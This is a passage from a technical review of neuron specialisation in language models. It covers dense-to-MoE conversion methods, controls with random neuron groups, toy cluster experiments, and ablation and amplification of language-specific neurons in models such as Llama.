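This fits the idea that layers differ in how specialised their neurons are, but the router could also explain it. Because the total number of running neurons is fixed, a larger shared expert mainly leaves the router fewer choices. If averaged gate vectors predict activity poorly in the first and last layers, a larger shared expert would help there whether or not the neurons are universal. A good control would assign the same sizes to the layers in random order, or give the first and last layers large shared experts without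 consulting the CVs. The researchers also chose the sizes by MMLU score, one of the five benchmarks they report.

*Spectral-MoE* (2026) starts from CMoE's groups and learns how many experts each layer should run, without using a formula based on CVs. The total number of experts is fixed for every token. Comparing the learned numbers with the share of specialised neurons in each layer would show whether the CV helps predict how many experts a layer needs.

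Using C4 web text instead of the Flan-v2 tasks for calibration lowered ExpertWeaver's average score on Qwen2.5-7B by only 1.2 points, and almost three quarters of that loss came from ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. If the groups reflected tasks, one might expect the choice of calibration texts to matter more.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of Flan-v2 tasks they used for calibration.

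| Calibration texts | Average score | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of Flan-v2 tasks | 63.9 | 47.3 |
| 50% of Flan-v2 tasks | 66.1 | 51.7 |
| 75% of Flan-v2 tasks | 65.6 | 46.8 |
| All Flan-v2 tasks | 67.0 | 53.5 |
| C4 web text | 65.8 | 49.1 |

Using more tasks generally helps, but using web text with no task labels works slightly better than using three quarters of the tasks. The ARC-Challenge score falls by almost five points between 50% and 75% of the tasks, then rises by almost seven. These swings suggest that the choice of samples, or the random starting points of k-means, can change the result by as much as the difference between Flan-v2 and C4. Repeating each condition with several random samples would show whether the 1.2-point gain is real. The number of samples also grew with the number of tasks, so the effect of diversity can't be separated from the effect of quantity.

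The gain may be small because web text already contains most of the variety in Flan-v2, so profiles from both sources show the same specialisation. Alternatively, the score may depend mostly on finding the strongest neurons, which almost any English text would reveal. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the groups themselves. If the same pairs of neurons end up in the same routed experts with both C4 and Flan-v2, the groups are a stable property of the model. If the pairs are mostly different but the scores are similar, the exact grouping has little effect on the score.

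CMoE was more sensitive to the kind of calibration text. When Pei and colleagues replaced eight WikiText samples with eight from C4, perplexity rose from 5.92 to 7.04 on WikiText and fell from 11.21 to 9.17 on C4, while MMLU fell from 44.0 to 42.3. They describe the results as consistent across sources, but perplexity on each dataset was lower when the samples came from that dataset. These models were also fine-tuned, and if the fine-tuning text changed along with the calibration text, that could account for much of the difference.

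### Results after further training

The profiles can also provide a starting point for training a much sparser model. Zhao and colleagues split Qwen2.5-7B into 62 routed blocks and two shared ones per layer, ran 14 of the routed blocks and both shared ones for each token, and trained the model on 200 billion tokens of educational web text. It averaged 63.5 on eight benchmarks, well below the original dense model's 72.5. OLMoE-1B-7B, an MoE that other researchers had trained from scratch, averaged 58.9 at its 500-billion-token checkpoint.

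This result is weak evidence about the original neurons. Training changed the weights, a trainable softmax router replaced the fixed choice of experts, and an added loss term favoured spreading tokens evenly over the experts. An MoE that starts with random weights can also develop specialised experts, so specialisation after 200 billion tokens may not come from the dense model. The setup also doesn't use the CVs, since every layer gets a shared expert of the same size. Unlike OLMoE, the converted model started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the comparison mostly shows the value of a strong starting model.

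The same caution applies to the finding that experts in layer 23 respond to different kinds of text, such as code and scientific papers. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they recorded the routing patterns before or after the additional training. If they recorded them after, the router may have learned the distinction during that training.

Loss curves from early in training are more informative. Over the first 5,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, the model that started from ExpertWeaver's groups had a lower loss than models that started from random weights or from the groups made by LLaMA-MoE, an older method. Both ExpertWeaver and LLaMA-MoE reuse a dense model's weights, so the difference in loss between them probably comes from how they arrange the neurons. But the arrangement includes the shared expert and the initial router as well as the routed groups, and any of these could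 have lowered the loss.

### Controls with random groups

Random groups would be a useful baseline because they can perform better than one might expect. Suppose that 5% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B matter for a given token and are spread randomly over 64 blocks. Each block then contains about 11 of them, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. Skipping 16 blocks at random would lose 25% of the important neurons on average. A perfect router that skipped the 16 blocks with the fewest important neurons would lose only about 16%, even though the groups have no structure. If the neurons were perfectly grouped, all the important ones would fit into four blocks and the model would lose none. A converted model can therefore beat random skipping without having meaningful groups.

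Four controls would separate the parts of ExpertWeaver that could explain its score.

| Control | What a comparison with ExpertWeaver would measure |
|---|---|
| Random routed groups of the same size, with the same shared expert | The benefit of grouping neurons by profile |
| A shared expert with 75% of the neurons and no router | The benefit of choosing experts for each token |
| The same groups, chosen after computing every gate value | The loss caused by the router |
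| A shared expert filled with the lowest-CV neurons | Whether steady neurons are the ones that should always run |

The random groups would need to be tested with both kinds of router. The average of 224 randomly chosen gate vectors is nearly the same for every group, so ExpertWeaver's router would have little basis for choosing between groups, and the random groups might do badly for that reason alone. Choosing groups after computing every gate value would remove this disadvantage.

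Zhao and colleagues ran none of these controls without further training. Pei and colleagues came closer by swapping parts between methods in Llama 2 7B, with the same sparsity and amount of fine-tuning. MoEfication's weight-based groups scored 35.2 on MMLU with MoEfication's own router and 37.3 with CMoE's router, while the complete CMoE method scored 44.0. The router therefore accounts for about two points of the improvement. The other seven or so come from changing the grouping and adding a shared expert at the same time. The shared expert could account for all of them, so Pei and colleagues' conclusion that their clustering itself helps doesn't follow.

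Pei and colleagues' comparison with LLaMA-MoE has the same limitation, because the two methods differ in the router and the shared expert as well as the grouping. With a quarter of the neurons skipped and fine-tuning on about 2,000 samples, LLaMA-MoE averaged 41.2 on their five main benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for CMoE. Bamba and colleagues describe LLaMA-MoE as assigning neurons to groups at random and then training a router that also starts out random. Such a router has little chance to learn from so few samples.

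Bamba and colleagues also compared ways of grouping neurons within single layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3, measuring how accurately each converted layer reproduced the dense layer's output. The squared errors of LLaMA-MoE, its successor LLaMA-MoE-v2 and CMoE were from 2 to more than 41 times as large as those of the learned groups. This is good evidence that grouping affects a layer's accuracy, but the comparison didn't include ExpertWeaver, so it doesn't show how much better than random ExpertWeaver's profile-based groups are.

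Even if groups of neurons with similar profiles clearly outperformed random groups, this would show only that such neurons tend to be needed on the same tokens. A group could pass that test by responding to punctuation or to a particular prompt format. To show that a group contributes to translation, for example, researchers would have to remove it and find that this harms translation more than it harms other tasks, and more than removing an equally active group of other neurons does.

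## How training can produce specialised neurons

Gradient descent adjusts all the neurons in a dense model to reduce the same prediction error. Training doesn't assign them separate roles, but neurons can still specialise if doing so helps reduce that error. Researchers can study this most easily in small networks, where they design the data and so know what there is to specialise in.

### A network trained on clusters

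Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks on data made of clusters, each with its own rule for computing the target. In their main experiment, an input is a list of 60 numbers from one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers identify the cluster. In cluster c, the c-th number is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The next 25 numbers vary randomly, and the target depends on only one of them, in position 25 + c. The last ten are irrelevant. The network never receives the cluster labels, so for an input from cluster 3, it has to detect that the third number is near 1 and then apply cluster 3's function, such as a sine or a cubic, to the 28th number.

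The networks have one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, and the researchers compared ReLU, GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU versions, each trained on 500,000 examples. Let μ_c be the direction that identifies cluster c, and v_c the direction that determines the target there. The specialisation score of a neuron with weight vector w is

S = max over c of √((w · μ_c)² + (w · v_c)²) / ‖w‖

The score, S, is 1 if the weights lie entirely in the plane of one cluster's two directions. A gated neuron has a gate vector and an up vector. The researchers score each vector and keep the lower score, so both must align with the same cluster for S to be high. They call a neuron specialised if S is at least 0.9. "Aligned" is a clearer name for these neurons, because S measures weights, while the CV and LAPE measure activity.

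The monosemanticity score measures activity. If h is the neuron's activation and c is the cluster that its weights align with, then

M = (mean of h² in cluster c) / (sum of the means of h² in all clusters)

For gated neurons, h is the gated product, not the gate value. A neuron that responds equally to all 25 clusters has an M of 0.04.

### Aligned weights without exclusive firing

A neuron can have perfectly aligned weights and still respond to every cluster. For example, a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 on v_c, a weight of r on μ_c and a bias of −r has all its weights in cluster c's plane. S is therefore 1 for any r, but M varies greatly with r.

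| r | S | M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | above 0.99 |

When r = 0, the neuron reads the number that matters in cluster c, but that number varies in the same way in every other cluster. The neuron stays inactive in the other clusters only if it has a large weight on μ_c together with the negative bias.

The trained networks had both properties to different degrees. In the table, the number of aligned neurons is the aligned share multiplied by the number of active neurons.

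| Network | Active neurons | Share of active neurons aligned | Aligned neurons | Mean M of aligned neurons | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | about 609 | 0.65 | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | about 335 | 0.44 | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | about 180 | 0.95 | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | about 144 | 0.67 | 0.005 |

When the researchers randomised the weight directions, essentially no neurons reached the threshold, so the alignment comes from training. SwiGLU predicted best even though its aligned neurons fired less exclusively than ReGLU's, so exclusive firing isn't necessary for good predictions. ReGLU doesn't always have fewer aligned neurons. With 50 clusters whose directions were not at right angles, 75.3% of ReGLU's neurons were aligned, compared with 39.9% of SwiGLU's.

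The percentages of aligned neurons are hard to compare because each is a share of the network's active neurons, and the number of active neurons differs between networks. Abedsoltan and colleagues define the active neurons as the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of total importance. They calculate a neuron's importance from the lengths of its input weights and the size of its output weight. SwiGLU's share of aligned neurons is nearly four times ReLU's, but the ReLU network has about four times as many aligned neurons. As a share of all 4,096 neurons, the figures are about 15% for ReLU and 3.5% for SwiGLU.

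The importance formula for gated neurons also depends on the arbitrary scale of the up vector, so the count of 249 is not exact. The selection does find the neurons that matter, since removing all the others from the SwiGLU network raised its test error only from 0.0051 to 0.0052.

### What the gate would show

The cluster data provide a known answer against which to check gate readings. If a SwiGLU neuron has no biases, its gate vector points along v_c and its up vector points along μ_c, then its up value is about 1 in cluster c and near zero elsewhere. The neuron therefore responds mainly to its own cluster, with an M of 0.73. But its gate values have the same distribution in every cluster, so their average is the same everywhere, their CV is zero, and even a comparison of the full distributions would show no difference between clusters.

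With the two vectors swapped and a suitable bias, the gate would identify the cluster. However, a Swish gate doesn't close completely. If its value is 1 in the neuron's own cluster and −0.2 in each of the other 24, M is only

1 / (1 + 24 × 0.2²) = 0.51

The small leaks add up to almost half of the neuron's activity. This might explain why SwiGLU neurons had a lower M than ReGLU neurons, whose gates can reach exactly zero, although the paper doesn't test this. Judged by activation rate, the neuron looks perfectly selective, at 100% in one cluster and zero in the others. Its CV depends on how gate values are treated. It is negative with signed values, so the neuron would count as consistent, but it would be 0.68 with absolute values, just above Zhao and colleagues' cut-off.

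### Why a neuron settles on one cluster

Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that neurons align with single clusters in a simpler version of the problem, with ungated ReLU neurons, one cubic function for all clusters, unlimited data and very small initial weights. At first the network's output is almost zero, so the neurons barely affect one another. Each neuron turns towards the direction in which its own output correlates most strongly with the target. If a weight vector of length 1 has components b_c along μ_c and ρ_c along v_c, the size of this correlation is proportional to

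|Σ b_c p(b_c) ρ_c³|, summed over all clusters c

where p is the density of the standard bell curve. Each term multiplies several components together, so spreading the weights over more clusters makes the total smaller. If a neuron takes the best direction for one cluster and splits it evenly between two, the correlation falls to about 53% of its previous value. The researchers show that such mixed directions are unstable. A small lead for one cluster grows until the neuron has almost no weight on the others.

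The cluster a neuron settles on depends on its random starting direction, and all clusters are equally likely. With enough neurons, every cluster therefore gets some without a router assigning them. For 25 clusters, the theorem's bound implies that 196 neurons are enough to cover all of them with at least 99% probability. But the theorem covers only the alignment of weights early in training, so it doesn't guarantee that each neuron fires only for its own cluster. It also doesn't apply to gated neurons.

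### Learning from fewer examples

Specialisation also helps networks learn from limited data. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared their networks with a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a method that learns which input directions matter but applies the same weighting to all the data. With one or two clusters, the RFM did about as well as the networks. With 10 or 50 clusters, nearly every direction matters for some cluster, so a single weighting helps little, and the networks did better. Given enough data, the networks did nearly as well as separate RFMs that were given the true cluster labels. The gated networks needed less data than the ungated ones, but all had 4,096 neurons, so the gated ones also had nearly twice as many parameters.

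A second theorem covers the case where the number of clusters K grows. The error of the best-fitting ReLU network of limited weight size goes to zero with on the order of K⁷ examples, while the RFM's error doesn't go to zero with any number of examples that grows as a fixed power of K. The theorem assumes that the best-fitting network can be found and doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. The result may also depend on the setup. As Abedsoltan and colleagues mention, Kawata and colleagues proved in 2025 that an MoE can detect a similar cluster structure where, under their assumptions, an ordinary network trained with comparable effort cannot.

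In a further experiment, closer to how activation profiles are used in practice, the researchers grouped inputs to trained ReLU networks by which neurons contributed most to the output. They then fitted a separate predictor to each group, and these predictors did nearly as well as ones fitted to the true clusters. The pattern of activity across neurons therefore contained most of the information about the clusters, although the researchers had to specify the number of clusters in advance.

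Language models differ from these networks in ways that could make specialisation weaker or harder to see. The networks have one hidden layer, no residual stream, and over 80 neurons for each cluster. Their clusters are equally common and well separated. A sentence can be legal, French and a question at once, and a language model probably must represent far more such properties than it has neurons in a layer, which encourages polysemantic neurons. Without known clusters, nobody can compute S for a language model. One can compute a version of M over tasks, but like the CV, it depends on the choice of tasks. The experiment shows that ordinary training can divide work among neurons without a router, but not how much it does so in Qwen2.5-7B.

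### Replacing a dense layer with experts

In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) looked for hidden experts in real language models. He trained dense layers and mixture-of-experts layers (MoEs) to imitate the middle feed-forward layers of Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and Gemma-270M on Wikipedia text. The MoEs had 10,000 or 100,000 small experts, and they imitated the original layers more accurately than dense layers with the same number of active neurons. This advantage disappeared when he replaced the real inputs with random Gaussian ones that had the same mean and covariance.

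One proposed explanation is that the inputs are sparse, meaning that each combines only a few directions from a large dictionary. An MoE can then give each direction its own expert and run only the experts an input needs. If the directions are also nearly at right angles, an MoE can provably approximate any linear function closely.

A linear function can be easy to approximate with an MoE even though it has no gates or specialised neurons, so a good approximation doesn't show that a layer contains an MoE. The experts in these experiments also had newly trained weights and far more neurons in total than the layers they imitated. Boix-Adsera's result supports the idea that a sparse computation can replace much of a dense layer. Zhao and colleagues' conversion of dense models into MoEs relies on the stronger claim that the layer's neurons already fall into useful groups.

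### Are neurons in MoEs easier to interpret?

If routing encourages specialisation, neurons in models trained as MoEs should be less polysemantic than those in dense models. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested this on six dense models and six MoEs. For each of 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX fractions and function calls in code, they used 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They picked the k neurons whose average gated products differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. They tried values of k from 1 to 64 in every layer, and in every expert of the MoEs, and reported the best result.

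MoEs did better than dense models, especially with a single neuron, where their scores were often close to perfect. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B. Models with sparser routing also tended to score higher. For example, Mixtral 8x7B, which runs two of its eight experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128.

Several features of the method favour MoEs. One is that each expert's classifier used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the tokens were already partly sorted. If 90% of those tokens are examples of the concept, a classifier that labels every token as an example gets an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.95. The same classifier gets 0.67 on the balanced tokens used for dense models. The published description of the method doesn't mention rebalancing the tokens after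 routing.

The number of candidates also differs. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, each of which would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens on average, with a quarter of those reserved for testing. The best of thousands of results on such small samples can be high by luck. Because sparser models tend to have more experts and fewer tokens per expert, luck could also produce some of the trend with sparsity. One could check this by testing expert neurons on all 5,000 tokens and counting their activation as zero when the router skips them.

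Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) made a more closely matched comparison in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, training dense and MoE models on 10 billion tokens each with about the same computation per token. A language model then described what each coordinate of a feed-forward layer's output responded to, and tested the description on new passages. A description scored higher if it fitted its coordinate better than other coordinates' descriptions did. The dense model scored 0.375 and the standard MoE 0.268. A third design, in which each expert writes to its own output coordinate, scored 0.523.

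This doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues. An output coordinate is a sum over many neurons, so individual neurons could be more specialised in the MoE while their sums are harder to interpret. But the result does show that routing alone doesn't make every part of a model easier to interpret.

### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Trained MoEs also offer a picture of what a hidden MoE in a dense model might look like. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined six of them with nine groups of text, covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. All the subjects except code came in two formats, free text and multiple choice. The researchers scored each neuron by

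I = √(Σ (r a)²) ‖d‖, summed over all tokens in the group

where r is the routing weight of the neuron's expert, a is the gated product and d is the down vector. This score is based on write size, so it avoids the problem of the up vector's arbitrary scale.

In each layer, they selected the 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores for each group. They then compared selections made from separate sets of 64 documents, and repeated the comparison with two controls.

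| Score based on | Overlap within a group | Overlap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 58–74% | 15–24% |
| Average per token sent to the expert | 49–64% | 16–27% |
| Only token types that occur in every group | 72–86% | 29–48% |

Random selections would overlap by about 6%. The per-token average removes the effect of how many tokens each expert receives, and a large difference remains, so the selection doesn't just reflect how often the router uses an expert. In the last control, overlap between groups rises when the tokens are the same, which shows that shared vocabulary matters. But even the same tokens produce different selections in different contexts. That control uses only 6 to 11 token types, so it provides little evidence about less common words.

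Only 10–24% of neurons were clear specialists, with a score at least twice as high in one group of text as in any other. The specialised neurons were concentrated in certain experts but did not fill them. For a typical group of text, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons selected for that group alone, but many of these experts also served other groups.

The division appears early in training. After 20 billion tokens, neuron selections already overlapped much more within groups than between them. But in OLMoE, the correlation between neurons' importance at the first and last pre-training checkpoints was only 0.34. A model can therefore keep separate neurons for mathematics and medicine throughout training while many individual neurons change roles.

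These results complicate the idea of a hidden MoE. Training doesn't produce one expert per subject even when a model has a router and separate experts from the start. Herbst and colleagues found that many experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, which can occur in texts on any subject. If a dense model contains similar groups of neurons, averages over Flan-v2 tasks may be too coarse to reveal them. A dense layer whose neurons respond more strongly to certain tasks could also resemble the inside of a single mixed expert more than a set of separate experts.

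Zhou and colleagues did not include a dense model, so we can't tell from their overlaps how much of the specialisation comes from routing. Their score would work for a dense model if every routing weight were set to 1. Applying it to dense and MoE models trained on the same data, such as those of Mankash and colleagues, would show whether a dense model separates subjects as strongly as an MoE model does.

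## What happens when the selected neurons are removed

If certain neurons are needed specifically for French text, removing them should make the model worse at French and barely affect other languages. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on languages because a text's language is usually clear, whereas a question about drug doses could count as medicine, chemistry or arithmetic.

Removal experiments can support three conclusions, which papers often conflate. The neurons may carry information the model needs. They may be specific to a category, so that removing them mostly harms performance on that category. Or they may form a module, a set of neurons that work together on one category and could do so largely without the rest of the layer.

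### Measuring the damage

The usual measure of damage is the increase in loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. An increase of 1 multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. Let D(k, l) be the increase on language l after an intervention on the neurons selected for language k. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, the study that introduced the overlap method, defines selectivity as

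selectivity = Σ D(k, k) / Σ (average of D(k, l) over all l ≠ k), with both sums over all languages k

Selectivity is the on-target damage divided by the off-target damage, so it doesn't measure how large the damage is. An intervention that adds 0.1 to the loss on French and 0.001 elsewhere has a selectivity of 100, although the model's French is nearly intact. One that adds 2 on French and 0.1 elsewhere ruins the model's French but has a selectivity of only 20. An ablation study therefore also has to report the on-target damage and the effect of removing the same number of random neurons.

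The result also depends on what replaces the gate value. Tang and colleagues use zero. The overlap study uses the neuron's average over the non-target languages, which keeps the value within its usual range. But this choice biases the result towards high selectivity, because on non-target text the replacement is close to the neuron's normal value and can do little damage.

### The first ablations

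In 2024, Tang and colleagues set the gate values of the LAPE neurons to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had removed. When they computed the entropy from average gate values instead of activation rates, the selected neurons were less language-specific, and removing the Indonesian ones also worsened performance in Spanish.

They then had GPT-4 grade the 70-billion-parameter model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

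| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Performance in each language dropped most when that language's own neurons were removed, while removing random neurons had little effect. But removing the Spanish neurons hurt performance in French almost as much as removing the French neurons did. In one example, the model without its Chinese neurons answered a question written in simplified Chinese with a mixture of traditional characters and English. The answer still described a climber's excitement on the summit of Everest, as asked, so the removal affected the written form more than the content.

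Multiple-choice tests give different results. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) zeroed each language's LAPE neurons in Llama 2 7B and measured accuracy in that language. Accuracy stayed the same in English, fell by 0.6 points in Chinese and rose by 1.1 points in Vietnamese. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by 3.3, 3.1 and 1.2 points, perhaps because a random selection includes more neurons that every language uses. The Chinese and Vietnamese scores could not fall far, since the intact model got 35% and 37% and guessing gives 25%. Still, a neuron can help the model write Vietnamese without helping it answer multiple-choice questions in Vietnamese.

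Le and Li's own method selects neurons by their estimated contribution to the output. Removing the Vietnamese neurons it selected cut Vietnamese accuracy from 37.2% to 22.3%, but also cut English accuracy from 45.8% to 35.2%. Le and Li call these neurons selective but non-exclusive. The method failed for Chinese, where removing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in Chinese and 3.8 points in Vietnamese.

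### Neurons selected by overlap

The overlap method picks neurons whose gate values have clearly different distributions in different languages, whether or not the gates open. The table compares its single-language neurons with LAPE's in Llama 3.1 8B. The last four columns give the increase in loss on Wikipedia text in the target language.

| Language | LAPE neurons | Overlap neurons | LAPE, zero | Overlap, zero | LAPE, mean | Overlap, mean |
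|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.332 | 0.009 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.075 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 0.406 | 0.881 | 0.918 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0.239 | 0.419 | 0.336 | 0.605 |
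| Average | 655 | 425 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.20 |

With mean replacement, removing the overlap neurons causes 4.9 times as much on-target damage per neuron as removing LAPE's. The published figures for SmolLM3-3B give a ratio of about 4.6. However, the ratio depends heavily on the intervention and the model. With zero replacement in Llama, it falls to about 2.4, and removing the overlap neurons does slightly less total damage than removing LAPE's. In Qwen3-4B, the ratio is only about 1.3, even with mean replacement.

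When the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selected in Llama were replaced by their mean, the loss on their target language rose by an average of 0.10. Replacing the 1,983 that only the overlap method selected raised it by 0.30, with about a fifth as much damage to other languages. LAPE therefore selects many neurons that have little effect on their target language and misses many that have a larger one.

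The 27 neurons selected for Chinese alone have almost no effect, but 93% of the neurons that the overlap method associates with Chinese were selected for groups of languages. The largest group has 232 neurons and is specific to Chinese and Japanese. Replacing their gate values raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Someone who looked only for single-language neurons would wrongly conclude that Llama has almost no neurons for Chinese.

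Mean replacement shifts each gate value a long way on target text, so the damage might come from the size of the shift. To test this, the researchers shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The loss rose by only 0.013 on both target and other languages, so the damage evidently depends far more on which neurons are shifted than on the size of the shift.

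The damage also extends beyond next-token prediction. On a reading comprehension test, removing the overlap neurons lowered Llama's score in the target language by an average of 4.9 points, and removing LAPE's neurons lowered it by 2.8. The average change in other languages was below 0.1 points in both cases.

### English neurons that need to stay quiet

In the table, zeroing and mean replacement differ most on English. Setting the 188 overlap neurons to zero barely changes perplexity, while replacing them with their means more than quadruples it. Most of these neurons are less active on English than on other languages, so zero is close to their normal state on English text, and mean replacement opens gates that are normally nearly shut.

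The model can predict English without these neurons' output, but predicts it badly if they behave as they would on French or Japanese, so calling this intervention a removal would be misleading. The overlap method names a neuron after the smaller group of languages, so a neuron that is inactive on English and active on the other six is labelled an English neuron, though "non-English neuron" would describe it at least as well.

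A steering experiment fits this interpretation. The researchers split the English neurons by the sign of their average gate value on English. They then tried to make Llama switch languages by setting the source language's neurons to their average values on other languages, and the target language's neurons to their average values on the target language. They used a classifier to check the language of the output.

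| English neurons used | Switched from English | Switched to English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 1% | 97% |
| Overlap, positive average | 15% | 96% |
| Overlap, negative average | 75% | 71% |

Using only the 68 highest-ranked negative neurons, to match the number of positive ones, gave 76% and 43%. The researchers conclude that the negative neurons form a distinct circuit for leaving English. A simpler possibility is that several languages share these neurons, and activating them makes all of those languages more likely. Zeroing the neurons on French or Japanese text would help distinguish between these explanations by showing whether processing those languages depends on them.

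The Spanish result is harder to explain. The Spanish neurons have an average gate value of about −0.01 on the other languages, so mean replacement and zeroing should have nearly the same effect. But mean replacement increases the loss by 1.84, while zeroing increases it by 0.17. About 2% of the Spanish neurons, or roughly a dozen, have a negative average on Spanish. If those few are strongly active on other languages, they could cause most of the damage. Replacing them separately would show whether they do.

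### Intervening on the gate or the gated product

Gate values determine only part of a neuron's output, so the researchers repeated the experiment with gated products. The table gives selectivity in Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text, calculated as the average of the seven languages' ratios. This method gives higher numbers than the formula above.

| Neurons selected by | Values replaced | LAPE | Overlap |
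|---|---|---|---|
| Gate value | Gate value | 22.8 | 273.7 |
| Gated product | Gate value | 4.5 | 193.9 |
| Gated product | Gated product | 3.9 | 97.2 |

LAPE fails on gated products because it only counts how often a value is positive, and a gated product is positive about half the time in every language, which makes the rates nearly identical. The overlap method uses the whole distribution of values and is affected much less.

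Replacing the gated product instead of the gate value halves the overlap method's selectivity again. Positive and negative products partly cancel in an average, so a neuron's averages differ less between languages and the replacement is a smaller change. Also, a neuron's output still varies with its up value when the gate value is fixed, but is the same on every token when the gated product is fixed. The lower selectivity in the last row therefore doesn't mean that gated products matter less.

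### Amplifying language neurons

Researchers can also activate the neurons, rather than remove them, to see whether the model changes language. Tang and colleagues found that raising the Indonesian neurons' activations to their average on Indonesian text increased the share of Indonesian questions that Llama 2 answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%. In 2025, researchers extended this to more languages and studied whether the model also becomes better at using them.

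Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) tested 18 languages in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*. Replacing the gate values of LAPE neurons with high values from the target language shifted the model towards that language in over 90% of cases on average. But they counted any increase, however small, in the probability of the target-language answer relative to the source-language one as a shift. Even setting the English neurons to zero counted as a shift from Indonesian towards English in 84% to 100% of cases. This may have raised their gate values, since a closed Swish gate has a slightly negative value.

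Their translation results show the effect of amplification more clearly. SeaLLMs-v3 7B, a model trained mainly for Southeast Asian languages, translated from English with and without an instruction that named the target language. The BLEU scores measure how closely each translation matches a reference.

| Target and prompt | Normal | Neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|
| French, language named | 30.5 | 29.1 |
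| French, language not named | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Indonesian, language named | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Indonesian, language not named | 0.5 | 26.9 |

Amplifying a language's neurons steers the model toward writing in that language, but less effectively than naming the language in the prompt. If the prompt already names it, amplification adds little. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and test. Amplifying another language's neurons usually reduced accuracy, by up to 7 points on average.

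Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, combined removal and amplification. They zeroed the neurons of the question's language and added the target language's average gate values to the current ones, which preserves some of the variation between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this produced the target language in 55% of cases, compared with 43% when the averages replaced the current values. The test used only six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", translated into 21 languages. The method worked best for languages such as Chinese, Korean and German, and poorly for languages that are probably rare in the training data.

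When Gurgurov and colleagues zeroed the English neurons, the model sometimes answered English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. When they zeroed the neurons for more languages, it answered in others, such as Arabic, Thai and Chinese, though some answers were still in English.

The evidence on task performance is mixed. Gurgurov and colleagues report gains of up to 10–20% for some language pairs, often within one language family. Mondal and colleagues found that accuracy on inference and question answering improved by less than one point for low-resource languages. The studies used different interventions and languages, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Neither result is evidence that a language's neurons contain most of what the model needs to perform well in it.

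### Removing the most active neurons

Consistent neurons call for a different test. If they supply something that every task needs, removing them should harm everything. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, tried this in two models that describe images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP with a 7-billion-parameter language model. They showed each model 300 images from each of ten categories, such as dogs, trains and cups, with the prompt "Describe the object in this image". They ranked the neurons by

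importance = average of |gradient|^α · |activation|

where the gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to the neuron. For LLaVA they set α to 0, which leaves activation alone. For InstructBLIP they set it to 1, so its ranking doesn't test activity by itself. They then removed neurons from the top of the list until the model collapsed.

Removing five of the roughly 352,000 gated neurons in LLaVA's language model was enough to raise perplexity on the dog images from 2.2 to about 8,800. Removing the same five caused a collapse in all ten categories, and all five were in layers 1 and 30 of 32, counting from zero. Causing a collapse in InstructBLIP required removing between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the category. Lu and colleagues also report a collapse after removing four "neurons" from LLaVA's down projection, but those are coordinates of a layer's output, each of which sums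 contributions from thousands of gated neurons.

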